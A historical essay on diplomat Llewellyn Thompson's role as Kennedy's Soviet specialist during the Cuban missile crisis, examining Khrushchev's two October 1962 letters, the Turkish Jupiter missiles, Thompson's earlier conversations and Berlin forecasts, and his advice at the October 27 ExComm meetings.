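# Llewellyn Thompson and the Role of the Adversary Specialist in Nuclear Crises

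## The two Soviet letters and the adviser who knew Khrushchev

Llewellyn E. Thompson Jr. (1904–1972) was an American career diplomat who served as ambassador to the Soviet Union from 1957 to 1962 and then advised President John F. Kennedy during the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba. His reputation rests largely on one piece of advice. On October 27 Kennedy had two letters from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposing different terms for a settlement. Thompson, who knew Khrushchev personally, told Kennedy that a settlement on the milder terms was still possible. Kennedy replied on those terms, adding a secret promise to remove American missiles from Turkey, and the next day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles from Cuba.

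Thompson was an adversary specialist, an adviser whose standing rests on claimed knowledge of how an opposing leader or government thinks. Presidents have long had to decide how far to trust such advisers. The same question now applies to AI systems that researchers build, which are meant to answer as a particular foreign leader would or to predict that leader's behavior.

### Cuba, the quarantine and the ExComm

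On October 14, 1962, an American U-2 reconnaissance plane photographed missile sites in Cuba, and analysts found the missiles in its pictures the next day. According to *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (Welch and Blight, 1987), the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had reported by October 19 that the Soviets had three sites for SS-4 missiles, with four launchers each, and that two of the sites were already operational. The Soviets were also building twelve launch pads for the SS-5, which the agency expected to be ready in December. An SS-4 could fly 1,020 nautical miles, far enough to hit Savannah or New Orleans, and an SS-5 could fly more than twice as far. The CIA also reported 42 Il-28 light bombers, which could carry nuclear weapons about 600 miles.

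Kennedy announced the discovery on television on October 22 and then imposed what he called a quarantine, a naval blockade limited to military hardware. The navy let the tanker Bucharest through because it carried only oil. It boarded the Marucla, a Lebanese ship that had taken on dry cargo in a Soviet port. The quarantine did not affect the missiles already in Cuba, and Soviet crews kept building the launch sites.

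The JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Sixth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), from minutes kept by Bromley Smith, records Kennedy saying on October 26 that the missiles could be removed "only by invading Cuba or by trading". At the same meeting Adlai Stevenson, who was there as ambassador to the United Nations and not as the expert on the Soviets, predicted that in a trade they would ask for a guarantee of Cuba's territory and the dismantling of American missiles in Turkey. By the next morning Khrushchev had asked for both.

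The people around the table were the ExComm, the group of senior advisers Kennedy had convened for the crisis. He had been meeting with most of them since October 16, and he made the group official on October 22. Kennedy (1962), in *National Security Action Memorandum 196*, named himself chairman, set a daily meeting at 10 a.m. in the Cabinet Room and listed the members by office. The ones who matter most here are:

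- Dean Rusk, secretary of state, with his under secretary George Ball
- Robert McNamara, secretary of defense
- Douglas Dillon, secretary of the treasury
- Robert Kennedy, attorney general and the president's brother
- John McCone, director of the CIA
- General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services
- McGeorge Bundy, the president's national security assistant
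- Theodore Sorensen, his counsel and speechwriter
- Thompson, listed as "the Ambassador-at-Large"

Kennedy secretly taped many of the sessions, which is why later readers can follow them almost line by line.

Kennedy also had forces ready to attack Cuba. The Pentagon had sent some 100,000 troops and more than 500 combat aircraft to Florida, and American strategic nuclear forces stood at Defense Condition 2, one step below a full war footing. Operation Plan 312 called for a major air strike, and Operation Plan 316 called for an invasion seven days later. In the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Eighth Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), from the afternoon of October 27, McNamara describes the strike as 500 sorties against the anti-aircraft sites, the Cuban fighter planes and the missiles themselves.

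The chiefs wanted to carry out both plans soon. The State Department's *Notes from transcripts of JCS meetings, October 27* record General Curtis LeMay of the Air Force proposing that morning that the chiefs recommend the plans again. By the end of the day, they had advised attacking no later than October 29. McNamara told them he would accept a recommendation to strike after a reasonable period if work on the sites continued, but not one to strike "now".

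### What Khrushchev proposed, twice

Khrushchev's first letter, a private one, reached the American embassy in Moscow at 4:43 p.m. on October 26, when it was still morning in Washington. The embassy had to translate and cable it, and Kennedy received it that night. It is long and emotional, with passages on the two wars Khrushchev had lived through and on a "knot of war" that would tighten if both sides kept pulling. The second letter, a public message, arrived while the ExComm was meeting on the morning of October 27. Kennedy read a news report of it aloud, and someone asked, "He didn't really say that, did he?" Rusk wanted to check whether this was the letter they had seen the night before, but it was a new one with new terms.

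| | First letter, October 26 | Second letter, October 27 |
|---|---|---|
| Channel | Private, through the embassy | Public, with a copy to U Thant, acting head of the United Nations |
| Soviet side | Declare that ships bound for Cuba "will not carry any kind of armaments" | "Remove from Cuba the means which you regard as offensive" |
| American side | Pledge not to invade Cuba or support an invasion; recall the fleet | Remove "analogous means from Turkey"; pledge not to invade Cuba |
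| Missiles already in Cuba | "The question of armaments would disappear" | Soviet withdrawal, with a pledge at the United Nations |
| Inspection | None mentioned | On the spot, by people whom the Security Council entrusts with it |
| Timing | None mentioned | Two or three weeks, "not longer than a month" |

The ExComm preferred the first letter because it left Turkey out, but that letter was much more weakly drafted than the second. In *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, Khrushchev (1962) never wrote that the missiles would be removed. His only outright commitment was to declare that Soviet ships would bring no more arms, and he had already explained that Cuba now had the arms it needed. He presented everything else as a prediction. If the Americans gave their assurances, the "question of armaments" would disappear, the destruction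 of weapons "would look different", and the need for Soviet "military specialists" on the island would end.

Soviet officers controlled the missiles, so if the specialists went home, the missiles presumably went with them. But a suspicious reader could also imagine the specialists leaving and the Cubans keeping the weapons, which would have been worse for Washington than the existing situation. Khrushchev added that he was not speaking for Fidel Castro, and he maintained throughout that the weapons were defensive, which left unclear what he thought he was being asked to remove.

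McNamara tended to question vague wording. When the Joint Chiefs gave him a paper urging "early and timely execution" of the air strike, he asked exactly what the phrase meant. On the morning of October 27 he was still calling Khrushchev's first letter "one deal", which Khrushchev had since replaced with another. But anyone who asked exactly what the letter's text meant had good reason to doubt that it was an offer.

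Khrushchev's long letter looked like a firmer offer than it was, partly because of an approach by Alexander Fomin, a Soviet embassy official whom Americans generally took for a senior KGB officer. On October 26, Fomin met John Scali, a correspondent for ABC News, for lunch at a Washington restaurant. He asked whether the United States would be interested in a bargain in which the Soviets removed the missiles for good and the Americans promised not to invade. Scali reported this to Rusk. *October 27, 1962* (Bundy and Blight 1987), an edited transcript of that day's tapes, shows Bundy treating the letter and Fomin's approach as parts of one proposal. But the explicit promise to withdraw the missiles came from Fomin, not the letter. If Fomin was not speaking for Khrushchev, the ExComm was reading terms into the letter that Khrushchev had not put there.

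In the second letter, *Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy*, Khrushchev (1962) was more explicit than in the first about what he would remove and what he wanted in return, but he also demanded more. Even these terms were somewhat ambiguous. Thompson pointed out that "means" could cover aircraft and technicians as well as missiles, in which case a like-for-like exchange would amount to abandoning the American base in Turkey.

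### The Jupiter missiles and why a public trade troubled NATO

The missiles Khrushchev wanted out of Turkey were Jupiters, first-generation intermediate-range nuclear missiles. Turkey had fifteen, and Italy had others. The United States had put them there under a decision by NATO, the alliance that bound it to defend Western Europe and Turkey. Turkey owned its missiles, and the United States kept custody of the warheads.

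Hardly anyone in Washington thought the Jupiters were much use. Rusk wrote to Blight in 1987 that officials joked about which way they would fly, and that he remembered hearing that a tourist with a .22 rifle could put holes in them from a public road. Kennedy had asked him early on to discuss their removal with the Turks, and in the spring of 1961 Rusk raised it with the Turkish foreign minister, Selim Sarper, during a walk in Ankara. Sarper objected that his government had only just persuaded parliament to pay Turkey's share of the cost. He also said Turkish morale would suffer if the Jupiters left before American submarines with Polaris missiles could replace them in the Mediterranean, which would not happen until 1963. Kennedy accepted a delay, so the missiles were still in Turkey in October 1962.

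Kennedy said that trading the obsolete Jupiter missiles in Turkey for the new Soviet ones in Cuba would seem very fair "to any man at the United Nations or any other rational man". His advisers worried that if the United States gave up Turkey's missiles to remove a threat to itself, every other ally would wonder what Washington might give up next. Bundy said that NATO would see the Americans as trying "to sell our allies for our interests", a view he called irrational and crazy, but also "a terribly powerful fact". Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, feared a wider Soviet demand to strip all of NATO of nuclear weapons. Raymond Garthoff, a State Department analyst, argued in a memorandum written the same day that the Jupiters, like Berlin, had little military value but mattered as symbols of the American promise to stand by each NATO member.

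Khrushchev made the problem worse by asking in public. In the JFK Library's *Summary Record of the Seventh Meeting of the Executive Committee* (1962), Kennedy complains that the Russians had chosen "the most difficult possible way" to raise the matter, since he could no longer talk to the Turks quietly. Before the morning session ended, the Turkish government had told the press that the proposal was not conceivable. Kennedy did not think this settled the matter. He feared he might bomb Cuba, and perhaps lose Berlin in return, to keep missiles he had wanted to scrap for more than a year. He would deal with the problem that evening through the secret Jupiter assurance, but in the morning the ExComm was considering only a public trade or no trade at all.

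### Thompson's place in the room

Thompson, who came from Colorado, went to Moscow during the Second World War speaking no Russian. According to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing The Kremlinologist*, he learned the language there and earned the Soviets' respect for sharing the hardship of the war years. He was ambassador to Austria from 1952 to 1957, then ambassador in Moscow until 1962, and came to know Khrushchev well there. Later that year he became ambassador-at-large, a senior diplomat with no single country to cover, and that office gave him a seat in the ExComm. Rickert (2018), reviewing the biography by Thompson's daughters, calls him "arguably the pre-eminent American Kremlinologist" of his time, meaning a specialist in how the Soviet leadership worked. Welch and Blight write that he was the only person in the ExComm with any extensive knowledge of the Soviets.

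Thompson's job differed from that of the others who briefed the president. McCone opened the meetings with intelligence, backed by his agency's photographs. The National Security Council's *Minutes of NSC 505th Meeting* (1962) show that the first twenty minutes of an earlier session went to aerial photographs and a joint report by two intelligence committees and the National Photographic Interpretation Center. Another analyst could look at the same photograph and disagree. Taylor spoke for the armed services and could say how many sorties they could fly, how soon, and how many days would separate the strike from the landing. Thompson made claims about what Khrushchev wanted and would do next. The evidence for those claims was mostly in his memory, where his colleagues could not inspect it.

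These roles overlap somewhat, since anybody can guess at an opponent's motives, and that morning nearly everybody did. Bundy supposed that hard-liners in Moscow had overruled Khrushchev. Nitze wondered whether the Soviets were taking one position in private and another to confuse the public. Dillon suspected a stalling tactic. But the others had a reason to defer to Thompson. After McNamara asked how to interpret the new terms and Bundy offered his guess, somebody asked, "What does Tommy say?"

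The ExComm had to choose which letter to answer because the two called for incompatible replies. Sorensen said that practically everyone there would favor the private proposal, and Rusk replied that they might not be offered the choice. Kennedy took the second letter to be the real Soviet position, since it was newer and the whole world had heard it. He expected that if he ignored Turkey, Khrushchev would raise it again after another day's work on the missile sites. If he took up the public offer, he might damage NATO by conceding more than Khrushchev had asked for the night before. If he held Khrushchev to the private one and Khrushchev refused, the plans for Monday were ready.

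## What Thompson knew about Khrushchev and predicted before October 27

Someone in the ExComm asked what "Tommy" thought because Thompson had dealt with Khrushchev in person for five years. Thompson had traveled around the United States with him in 1959, sat through conversations that lasted two or three hours, and could speak with him in Russian.

Some of the record of those years comes through Thompson's daughters, Jenny and Sherry Thompson, who wrote his biography. The National Security Archive, a Washington institute that collects declassified documents, published a set of his papers to mark the book. In their introduction to the set, Thompson and Thompson (2018) argue that long experience let him "correctly anticipate Khrushchev's reactions" in October 1962. The reviewer for The Strategy Bridge thought their research meticulous but also saw that they wanted to rescue their father from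 obscurity. Readers can check several of their claims against the cables he sent at the time.

### Four conversations

On May 4, 1959, Thompson asked Khrushchev about an American airplane that had entered Soviet airspace the previous September. American intelligence believed the Soviets had shot it down. Khrushchev denied it, called the loss an accident and said the Soviets had handed over the six bodies they found. They then discussed Vice President Richard Nixon's coming visit. Thompson complained that the United States had moved closer to the Soviet Union without getting anything in return, and Khrushchev said he would stop jamming American radio broadcasts if relations improved.

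Thompson learned that Khrushchev tolerated blunt talk and would say what he wanted in return for a concession, but he learned nothing reliable about the airplane. According to the summary published with Thompson's daughters' introduction, the Soviet record of the meeting is longer than his cable but agrees with it in substance, which is some evidence that he reported Khrushchev accurately.

The second conversation, on September 8, 1960, was about airmen from an American RB-47 reconnaissance plane whom the Soviets were holding. Khrushchev opened with a long lecture on "monopolistic capitalism" and on the U-2 spy plane the Soviets had brought down that May. He suggested that the Soviet Union had as much right to fire missiles with blank charges into the United States for target practice. Thompson argued with him about communism, listened to him on the American election, and returned to the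 airmen at the end. Khrushchev then said that his government would "most likely" take the same view as Thompson, meaning it would not try the men before the election and might release them afterward.

So Khrushchev could follow a tirade with a concession, and he considered how the timing of a concession would affect American politics. But he had promised only that his government would discuss the matter. Thompson's own government had told him that the U-2 flights were over, and his daughters write that he was furious to learn otherwise. Two years later he was still telling Kennedy that he "never could understand" why Khrushchev had made the affair public when he could have kept it quiet.

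The third conversation was about Berlin. West Berlin lay inside East Germany, and American, British and French troops had occupied it since World War II. Since November 1958 Khrushchev had been threatening to sign a separate peace treaty with East Germany, which he said would end the Western powers' rights in the city and give the East Germans control of the routes to it. On May 23, 1961, eleven days before he was to meet Kennedy in Vienna, he invited Thompson to his box at an American ice revue. They had supper at the intermission and did not return to the show. Khrushchev admitted that he had seen enough ice shows and wanted to talk about the summit.

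Thompson reported the talk the next day in the State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, warning that he had taken no notes and might have the order wrong. Khrushchev said he would sign the treaty that fall or winter if the two sides reached no agreement. Thompson told him that the United States would meet force with force. He then raised access, refugees and frontiers to find out which part of the problem Khrushchev cared about most. When Thompson suggested leaving things as they were, Khrushchev answered with some heat that the Americans apparently wished to damage Soviet prestige, which Thompson called "one of his most revealing remarks." Khrushchev said he had meant to act within six months, and thirty had passed. Thompson thought he was "groping for some possible way out of impasse" and suggested, as a purely personal idea, putting the question off for a number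 of years.

Khrushchev also suggested that each side might cut its troops in Germany by a third. The State Department kept the next few lines of the cable secret for decades. In them, Thompson replied that he refused to believe "your Germans are any better than ours", and Khrushchev laughed, reached across the table and said, "Let's shake on that," but afterward seemed embarrassed.

Thompson sent several more cables about the evening. In one, he wrote that he thought Khrushchev was "deadly serious" about the treaty and "most anxious" that the Vienna talks go well. In another, he recorded small details, including that Khrushchev drank five or six brandies despite having told him earlier that his doctor had forbidden hard liquor. This is roughly how Thompson used his acquaintance with Khrushchev to interpret him. He wrote down what Khrushchev had said, then separately what he thought it meant,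 and kept the odd details because they might matter later.

Khrushchev revealed much less about what he would do. When Thompson raised the refugees leaving through Berlin, Khrushchev brushed the subject aside, yet in August the East Germans closed the border there to stop them. According to the State Department's *Telegram 2888 from Moscow, May 24*, he also said that the Soviets would resume nuclear testing if the Americans did. The Soviets resumed testing that fall, before the Americans.

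Thompson's farewell talk with Khrushchev, on July 25, 1962, lasted an hour and fifty minutes. Soviet missiles and troops were already on their way to Cuba, but Thompson did not know it. In the translated Soviet record, the National Security Archive's *Minutes of the Conversation between N. S. Khrushchev and U.S. Ambassador* (1962), the two men mostly discuss Berlin and disarmament. Khrushchev mentions Cuba only in passing. He says that he might base fishing boats there and that an American destroyer had ordered a Soviet ship to stop nearby. He adds that the Americans dislike his good relations with Cuba and "we are not pleased with your bases surrounding us". The archive's summary describes him as "barely able to contain" his secret, but that is much easier to hear in the minutes if one knows what was on the ships, and a listener in July would have heard a familiar complaint.

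Khrushchev also asked Thompson to get American planes to stop diving at Soviet ships. Thompson confided that he had already pressed Washington on this and that the orders had changed. In hindsight, Khrushchev had a pressing reason to want fewer American pilots looking at his ships. About a week later, Kennedy offered, through a Soviet intelligence officer named Georgi Bolshakov, to suspend reconnaissance of Soviet ships bound for Cuba if Khrushchev would put the Berlin dispute on hold. Kennedy trusted Thompson to explain Khrushchev, but *The Presidential Recordings* (Naftali, 2001) points out that Thompson knew nothing of that meeting.

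According to the minutes, Khrushchev rejected the American disarmament plan because it would destroy Soviet missiles but leave American bases near the Soviet border. "We destroy our missiles, and you destroy your bases," he proposed. Thompson conceded that the bases no longer had much significance, but said they mattered to the Europeans' psychological well-being. Khrushchev answered that for the Soviet Union their meaning was physical. Thompson had therefore heard, three months early, the grievance that Khrushchev would raise in his second October letter, though he had no way of knowing that Khrushchev would soon have missiles in Cuba to bargain with.

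### A leader who looked for exits

Thompson had formed the outline of his view of Khrushchev before the ice show. In a cable for the new administration in early 1961, he wrote that the Soviet leaders had an "almost religious faith in their beliefs" but accepted that a major war would not achieve their aims. He called Khrushchev "probably most pragmatic and least dogmatic of all." He advised Kennedy to negotiate seriously and take some risks to reach agreements, because he thought any other course would end in war.

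Thompson also concluded from the conversations that Khrushchev committed himself loudly, hated to be seen backing down, and looked for a way out that would hide his retreat. He applied this view to the Paris summit of May 1960, which broke up when Khrushchev demanded that President Eisenhower apologize for the U-2. On August 8, 1962, Kennedy asked Thompson whether Khrushchev had wanted a way out of that quarrel or had been setting a trap. Thompson said he had always been convinced that Khrushchev meant to wreck the meeting. He supposed that the Presidium, the small body at the top of the Soviet Communist Party, had told Khrushchev that the German question was too dangerous to bring to a head, and that Khrushchev got out of it by making a demand Eisenhower could not accept.

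Khrushchev himself gave some support for this. In the farewell talk he claimed that he had given Eisenhower "an excuse to find a way out" by hinting that the president had not known about the flight, and he complained that Eisenhower had not used it. Whether or not he was sincere, his account shows that he was thinking about how leaders get out of positions they have taken.

Thompson's reading of Khrushchev was weaker on Kremlin politics. He had never watched the Presidium argue, and what he told Kennedy about it was guesswork, most of it prefaced with "I think." He also relied heavily on the Soviet quarrel with China to explain why Khrushchev had advertised his friendly talks with Eisenhower at Camp David, been so tough with Kennedy in Vienna, and then let the threat against Berlin drop. Because he used the quarrel to explain both friendliness and threats, it is hard to say what evidence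 would count against his explanation.

Thompson admitted his limits. Khrushchev had told him "I understand the President on this" about Kennedy's calling up troops in 1961, and Thompson said he was not sure what Khrushchev meant. He explained that conversation in Russian went so fast that he had little time to think. He also did not take Khrushchev's warmth as a sign of good faith. He told Kennedy that dealing with the Soviet leaders was "like dealing with a bunch of bootleggers or gangsters".

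Thompson had seen Khrushchev's pride and his way of bargaining many times, and Soviet note-takers had recorded some of the same scenes. But Thompson had to infer Khrushchev's secret decisions from the little that Khrushchev chose to reveal.

### The Berlin forecasts

Most of Thompson's forecasts before October 1962 concerned Berlin. An early example is a telegram, reprinted by Alpha History, that he sent four days after Khrushchev opened the Berlin crisis in 1958. Thompson wrote that he and the British and French ambassadors were "all three baffled" by some of it. They thought Khrushchev was most likely motivated by East Germany's weakness and West Germany's growing strength.

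By March 1961 he was more definite. According to Kempe's *Berlin 1961*, Thompson waited ten days and then flew 1,800 miles to Siberia to hand Khrushchev a letter from Kennedy. He found Khrushchev ashen and fixed on Berlin. The State Department's *Editorial Note* records that a week after the meeting, Thompson disagreed with every diplomatic colleague he had consulted. They expected that if there were no negotiations, Khrushchev would sign his treaty and start a Berlin crisis that year. Thompson thought Khrushchev would sign but would probably find some way to avoid an immediate crisis, such as telling the East Germans to leave Allied traffic alone for a time. Kempe also quotes a forecast from that month that the East Germans would seal the boundary through Berlin.

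| Date | Thompson's forecast | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May 1960 | After the Paris summit fails, Khrushchev will not use his stop in East Berlin to announce the treaty | He announced no treaty |
| March 1961 | Without negotiations he will almost certainly sign, but will try to avoid an immediate crisis | He threatened a crisis in Vienna in June, and by October 1962 he had still not signed |
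| March 1961 | East Germany will seal the boundary in Berlin | It did so in August 1961 |
| May 27, 1961 | He will put off a crisis until after his party congress, due that fall | Kennedy was seeking authority to call up 150,000 reservists by July 25, and the Berlin Wall went up in August |
| July 1962 | He will not go to war over Berlin, but will court world opinion, probably at the United Nations, before signing | The Americans found missiles in Cuba before he had made his move |

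Thompson's record is mixed and hard to score precisely. The 1960 forecast rests on his own recollection two years later, although Naftali's notes confirm that he sent cables of the kind he described in 1961 and 1962. The March forecast about the treaty applied only if there were no negotiations, and Soviet and American diplomats did go on talking. His best forecast was that the boundary would be sealed. His worst habit was taking the treaty threat nearly at face value, even though Khrushchev had been making it since 1958 and had let each deadline pass.

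Critics remember Thompson's cable of May 27, 1961, sent a week before the Vienna summit (State Department, *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union*, 1961). The American mission in Berlin had proposed a completely negative stand. Thompson objected that Khrushchev had staked his personal prestige on some action over Berlin, and that each side believed the other would not risk war. If both did what they had announced, he warned, they would lose control of events and find it harder to retreat. He put the chances of "war or ignominious Western retreat" in that case at close to 50-50.

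Thompson advised Kennedy to convince Khrushchev that the United States would keep its commitment to the people of Berlin but did not intend "to saw off limb on which he has crawled". The two leaders could then look for an arrangement that would "save face on both sides" and set the problem aside for the time being.

Near the end Thompson added that it was "quite possible" Khrushchev would try to slide over Berlin "in sweetness and light atmosphere", and that if he did, the president should force the issue. Some scholars later took the phrase as proof that Thompson had prepared Kennedy badly, because Khrushchev did not do this in Vienna. Thompson's daughters reply that these critics quote only part of the passage, and that he was warning Washington about a typical Khrushchev tactic and telling Kennedy to be ready for it.

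The cable supports his daughters' main point, since Thompson hedged the forecast and attached firm advice to it, but they overstate their case. He did not call sweetness and light a typical tactic. He drew the possibility from "his conversation with me", meaning the ice-show supper, where Khrushchev had told him that he would not take the same approach with Kennedy as with Thompson. Thompson seems to have based his forecast for the summit on the mood of the supper anyway. His daughters also say the American embassy in Bonn advocated a tough line, but Thompson argued in his cable against the mission in Berlin. The ambassador in Bonn wrote three days later to agree with him about playing for time and about forcing the issue.

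Kennedy came home from Vienna feeling that he had not been well prepared. He told the journalist James Reston, in an account that Kempe quotes, that Khrushchev "just beat the hell out of me", and he blamed the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs that April for making him look weak. According to Thompson's daughters, Thompson reported that the conference had gone "as expected". In August 1962 Thompson told Kennedy that he was still glad the meeting had taken place and that Khrushchev had been "very impressed" with the president's determination. Thompson doubted that the Bay of Pigs had mattered very much. I think his May 27 cable was good on the substance of the dispute and on how to leave Khrushchev room to maneuver, but poor on what Khrushchev would be like in person.

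### From the missiles to October 26

The people watching Berlin did not predict the missiles. Naftali summarizes three cables that Thompson sent in the days after the farewell talk, warning of a new campaign over Berlin. Through the late summer, Khrushchev and his officials kept saying that they would settle the matter after the American elections on November 6. Thompson and Kennedy could not see why Khrushchev was reopening a dispute that had reached a stalemate.

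The discovery of the missiles seemed to Thompson to solve the puzzle. Zelikow (2018) reconstructs his argument in *"Documentary Evidence" and Llewellyn Thompson's Berlin/Cuba Assessment of Soviet Motives*. The West had too few troops in Berlin to defend it, so it could deter a Soviet move only by threatening to escalate to nuclear war. That threat would work only if the Soviets believed the Americans felt safe enough to carry it out. Missiles in Cuba would make the Americans feel less safe just as Khrushchev pressed his demand.

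On October 18 Thompson sat in on Kennedy's meeting with the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, who spoke mainly about Berlin. Gromyko called the Western presence there a "rotten tooth" and said the Soviets would be "compelled" to act alone if talks in November failed. Kennedy already knew about the missiles but did not mention them. Six days later the State Department sent U.S. allies a guidance cable that Thompson had drafted. The cable described the missile deployment as "probably primarily geared to showdown on Berlin".

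Historians still argue over whether Berlin was the motive for the missiles, since no known Soviet document shows Khrushchev connecting the two plans. In October 1962 the idea made the missiles harder to tolerate. Kennedy adopted it and repeated it to the Joint Chiefs and congressional leaders. He expected that leaving the missiles alone would lead to a worse crisis within weeks, in which he would have to threaten nuclear war first. Thompson's confidence in the idea came less from his evenings with Khrushchev than from the secret traffic on Berlin, which, as Zelikow notes, most of the administration had never seen.

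The ExComm was weighing an air strike, with or without warning, against a blockade. Supporters of a blockade disagreed over whether to use it to open negotiations or to pair it with an ultimatum. Zelikow, who with Naftali and Ernest May edited the published transcripts of the meetings, writes that from October 18 to 20 Thompson opposed an attack without warning and preferred the blockade with an ultimatum. Under that plan, Kennedy would demand that Khrushchev remove the missiles already in Cuba, and would order a strike if he refused.

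This was harder advice than he had given on Berlin, when he wanted Kennedy to offer Khrushchev a face-saving delay. But like the earlier cables, it left Khrushchev a way to back down. Under an ultimatum, Khrushchev could still order his missiles home and explain the decision however he liked. An attack without warning would have killed Soviet soldiers and taken that choice away. A blockade followed by open-ended talks would have given him time to finish the sites, and Thompson had spent years watching him use talks to prolong disputes.

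Thompson and Thompson suggest that their father's greatest contribution in those thirteen days was to shift the group's thinking away from striking Cuba and toward making the Soviets remove the missiles themselves. Zelikow calls Thompson's judgment in the same debates "astonishingly good" but does not credit him with that shift. Rusk supported the daughters' claim in a 1987 letter to Sherry Thompson, writing that the written record was "very scanty" and would not reflect what her father had contributed. Rusk was in the room, which gives his account some weight, but he was writing twenty-five years later to a daughter of his late colleague.

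## What Thompson told Kennedy on October 27

Rusk called the written record of Thompson's advice scanty, but there are tapes of all three ExComm meetings on October 27, and Thompson spoke in each. The Miller Center at the University of Virginia, whose scholars edited the full transcripts, lists the meeting times as 10:05 to 11:55 a.m., 4:00 to 7:45 p.m. and 9:00 to 9:45 p.m.

Thompson spoke softly, and the recording equipment was poor. Several of his sentences trail off or have gaps in the transcript, which Bundy made and Blight abridged in 1987. Bundy described himself as a transcriber "with no claims to expert skill". Kennedy also came and went during the meetings, so he did not hear everything Thompson said.

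### The morning: a letter sent "without clearances"

In his first remark in the abridged transcript, Thompson said that if the Soviets raised their new proposal at the United Nations, Stevenson should immediately refuse to discuss the bases in Turkey. Bundy agreed that the problem was Cuba. Kennedy was wary of a flat refusal because he expected many people to find the Soviet terms reasonable, and he wanted to ask the Soviets what they were really proposing.

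Thompson then suggested that Khrushchev might have changed his terms because of a speech two days earlier by Bruno Kreisky, the Austrian foreign minister, who had raised the question of the missiles in Turkey. Thompson thought Khrushchev might have assumed that Washington had inspired the speech. Somebody else wondered whether the Russians had prompted Kreisky. If Thompson was right, Khrushchev had changed his terms because he believed the Americans would concede more, not because he had become dissatisfied with his first terms. Thompson did not say this in the morning, but he relied on it in the evening.

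Rusk asked Thompson what else they would have to publish if they released Khrushchev's first letter. Thompson thought they would have to publish the whole exchange, since Khrushchev had begun by acknowledging a letter from Kennedy. Kennedy said he could perhaps release the proposals without the letter.

Kennedy left the room soon afterward, and the tape ran out at about the same time. According to Macmillan's *Executive Committee Meeting Excerpts, October 27, 1962*, a selection for students from the Kennedy Library's transcripts, the next reel starts with about five minutes of low voices and side conversations. When the meeting resumed, McNamara's question about the added condition soon went to Thompson, who said Khrushchev had written the long letter himself. Rusk asked whether it had gone out without clearances, and Thompson said yes.

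Thompson did not explain how he knew, at least in the words that survive. He was probably judging by the style of the letter, which was long and emotional and which he called "almost incoherent" that evening. Rusk's "clearances" presumably meant the approval of Khrushchev's colleagues in the Presidium.

The claim could support opposite conclusions. If Khrushchev had written alone and in haste, the first letter was good evidence of what he personally would accept. But if his colleagues had since seen it and corrected him, the second letter was the Soviet government's position, and Khrushchev's own wishes mattered less. McNamara seems to have drawn something like the second conclusion, since he said at once that the change altered the kind of deal they were likely to get. Thompson did not choose between these readings, and Kennedy was not there to ask him.

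### The afternoon: Thompson argues against a trade

By the time the ExComm met again at four o'clock, the White House had issued a statement about "inconsistent and conflicting proposals" from Moscow, and Kennedy had decided that he wanted the Soviets to stop work on the missile sites first. The State Department's *NSC Executive Committee record of action, October 27* (1962) shows that he ordered a message asking U Thant to find out urgently whether they would.

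Kennedy did not expect the Soviets to agree. He thought that if he then had to attack Cuba, allies who had dismissed a missile trade would wish they had accepted it. He complained that no one had told NATO what the alternatives were.

Everything Thompson said that afternoon argued in some way against a trade. He proposed publishing the letters, saying that Khrushchev had broadcast his new proposal before Kennedy received it and that he would do the same to Khrushchev. He argued that this would turn the world's attention back to Cuba and make it harder for Khrushchev to keep building there. When Rusk passed on an idea from William Foster, the director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, that both sides hand their missiles to the United Nations for destruction, Thompson objected that the Soviets would not let anybody see their technology.

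Thompson then told Kennedy that he gathered a trade was "somewhat in your mind". He argued that it would leave Soviet planes and technicians in Cuba after the missiles had gone, which would be unacceptable and would put Kennedy in a worse position. Kennedy replied that American planes, technicians and guarantees would still be in Turkey. He said he was thinking about having to bomb Cuba, and possibly invade it, because he had refused to take missiles out of Turkey, and added that "we all know how quickly everybody's courage goes when the blood starts to flow".

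Thompson's objection depended on reading the word "means" in Khrushchev's second letter broadly, so that Kennedy could get Soviet aircraft out of Cuba only by taking American aircraft out of Turkey. Kennedy was thinking of a simpler exchange of missiles for missiles, and he minded the symmetry less than Thompson did. The objection was also not really about Khrushchev, so any of Kennedy's other advisers could have made it, and it did not persuade Kennedy.

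Sorensen then suggested trying a private letter to Khrushchev for 24 or 48 hours. If Khrushchev accepted, Sorensen said, they would not have broken up NATO over an issue that never needed to be raised there.

### "I don't agree, Mr. President"

Rusk read out a reply to Khrushchev that Stevenson had drafted, and Kennedy concluded that Khrushchev would probably reject it. Kennedy said the United States was not going to get the weapons out of Cuba by negotiation without taking its own out of Turkey. He then told Thompson that Khrushchev would not take the missiles out now that he had made his demand public.

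Thompson told Kennedy, "I don't agree, Mr. President", and said there was still a chance to "get this line going". Kennedy asked whether he meant that Khrushchev would back down. Thompson answered that Khrushchev had already put forward the other, earlier proposal. When Kennedy objected that the public proposal had become the Soviet position, Thompson said it might only be meant to pressure the Americans into accepting the first. According to Bundy and Blight, he added that the important thing for Khrushchev was to be able to say "I saved Cuba, I stopped an invasion". Thompson thought Khrushchev could get away with that if he wanted to. Khrushchev had "had a go at this Turkey thing", Thompson said, and they could discuss it later.

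Kennedy did not say that he was persuaded, but he began trying out an ending for the letter. A minute or so later, he said they had to decide whether they could get a deal on Cuba alone or had to accept Khrushchev's linking of Cuba to Turkey. "Tommy doesn't think we do," he said, adding that he did not see how Khrushchev could remove the missiles from Cuba without getting anything in Turkey after demanding it in public. Thompson answered that Khrushchev, even in the public letter, had said the American threat to Cuba started everything, and that Khrushchev could now say he had removed that threat. Robert Kennedy said Khrushchev must have been a little shaken up to send the first letter at all. The president replied that the first letter was from the night before.

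Another version of the exchange attributes the central remark, about saving Cuba, to McCone instead of Thompson. It appears in *Llewellyn Thompson* (Beach Combing, 2012), a post by a pseudonymous history blogger, who quotes pages 427 and 428 of a printed transcript. Those page numbers fall within the four o'clock meeting in the Miller Center's volume, so the blogger was probably copying from there. Most of the other differences are trivial. Kennedy asks "That he'll back down?" where Bundy heard "He'll back down?", and Thompson's remark about pressure is missing.

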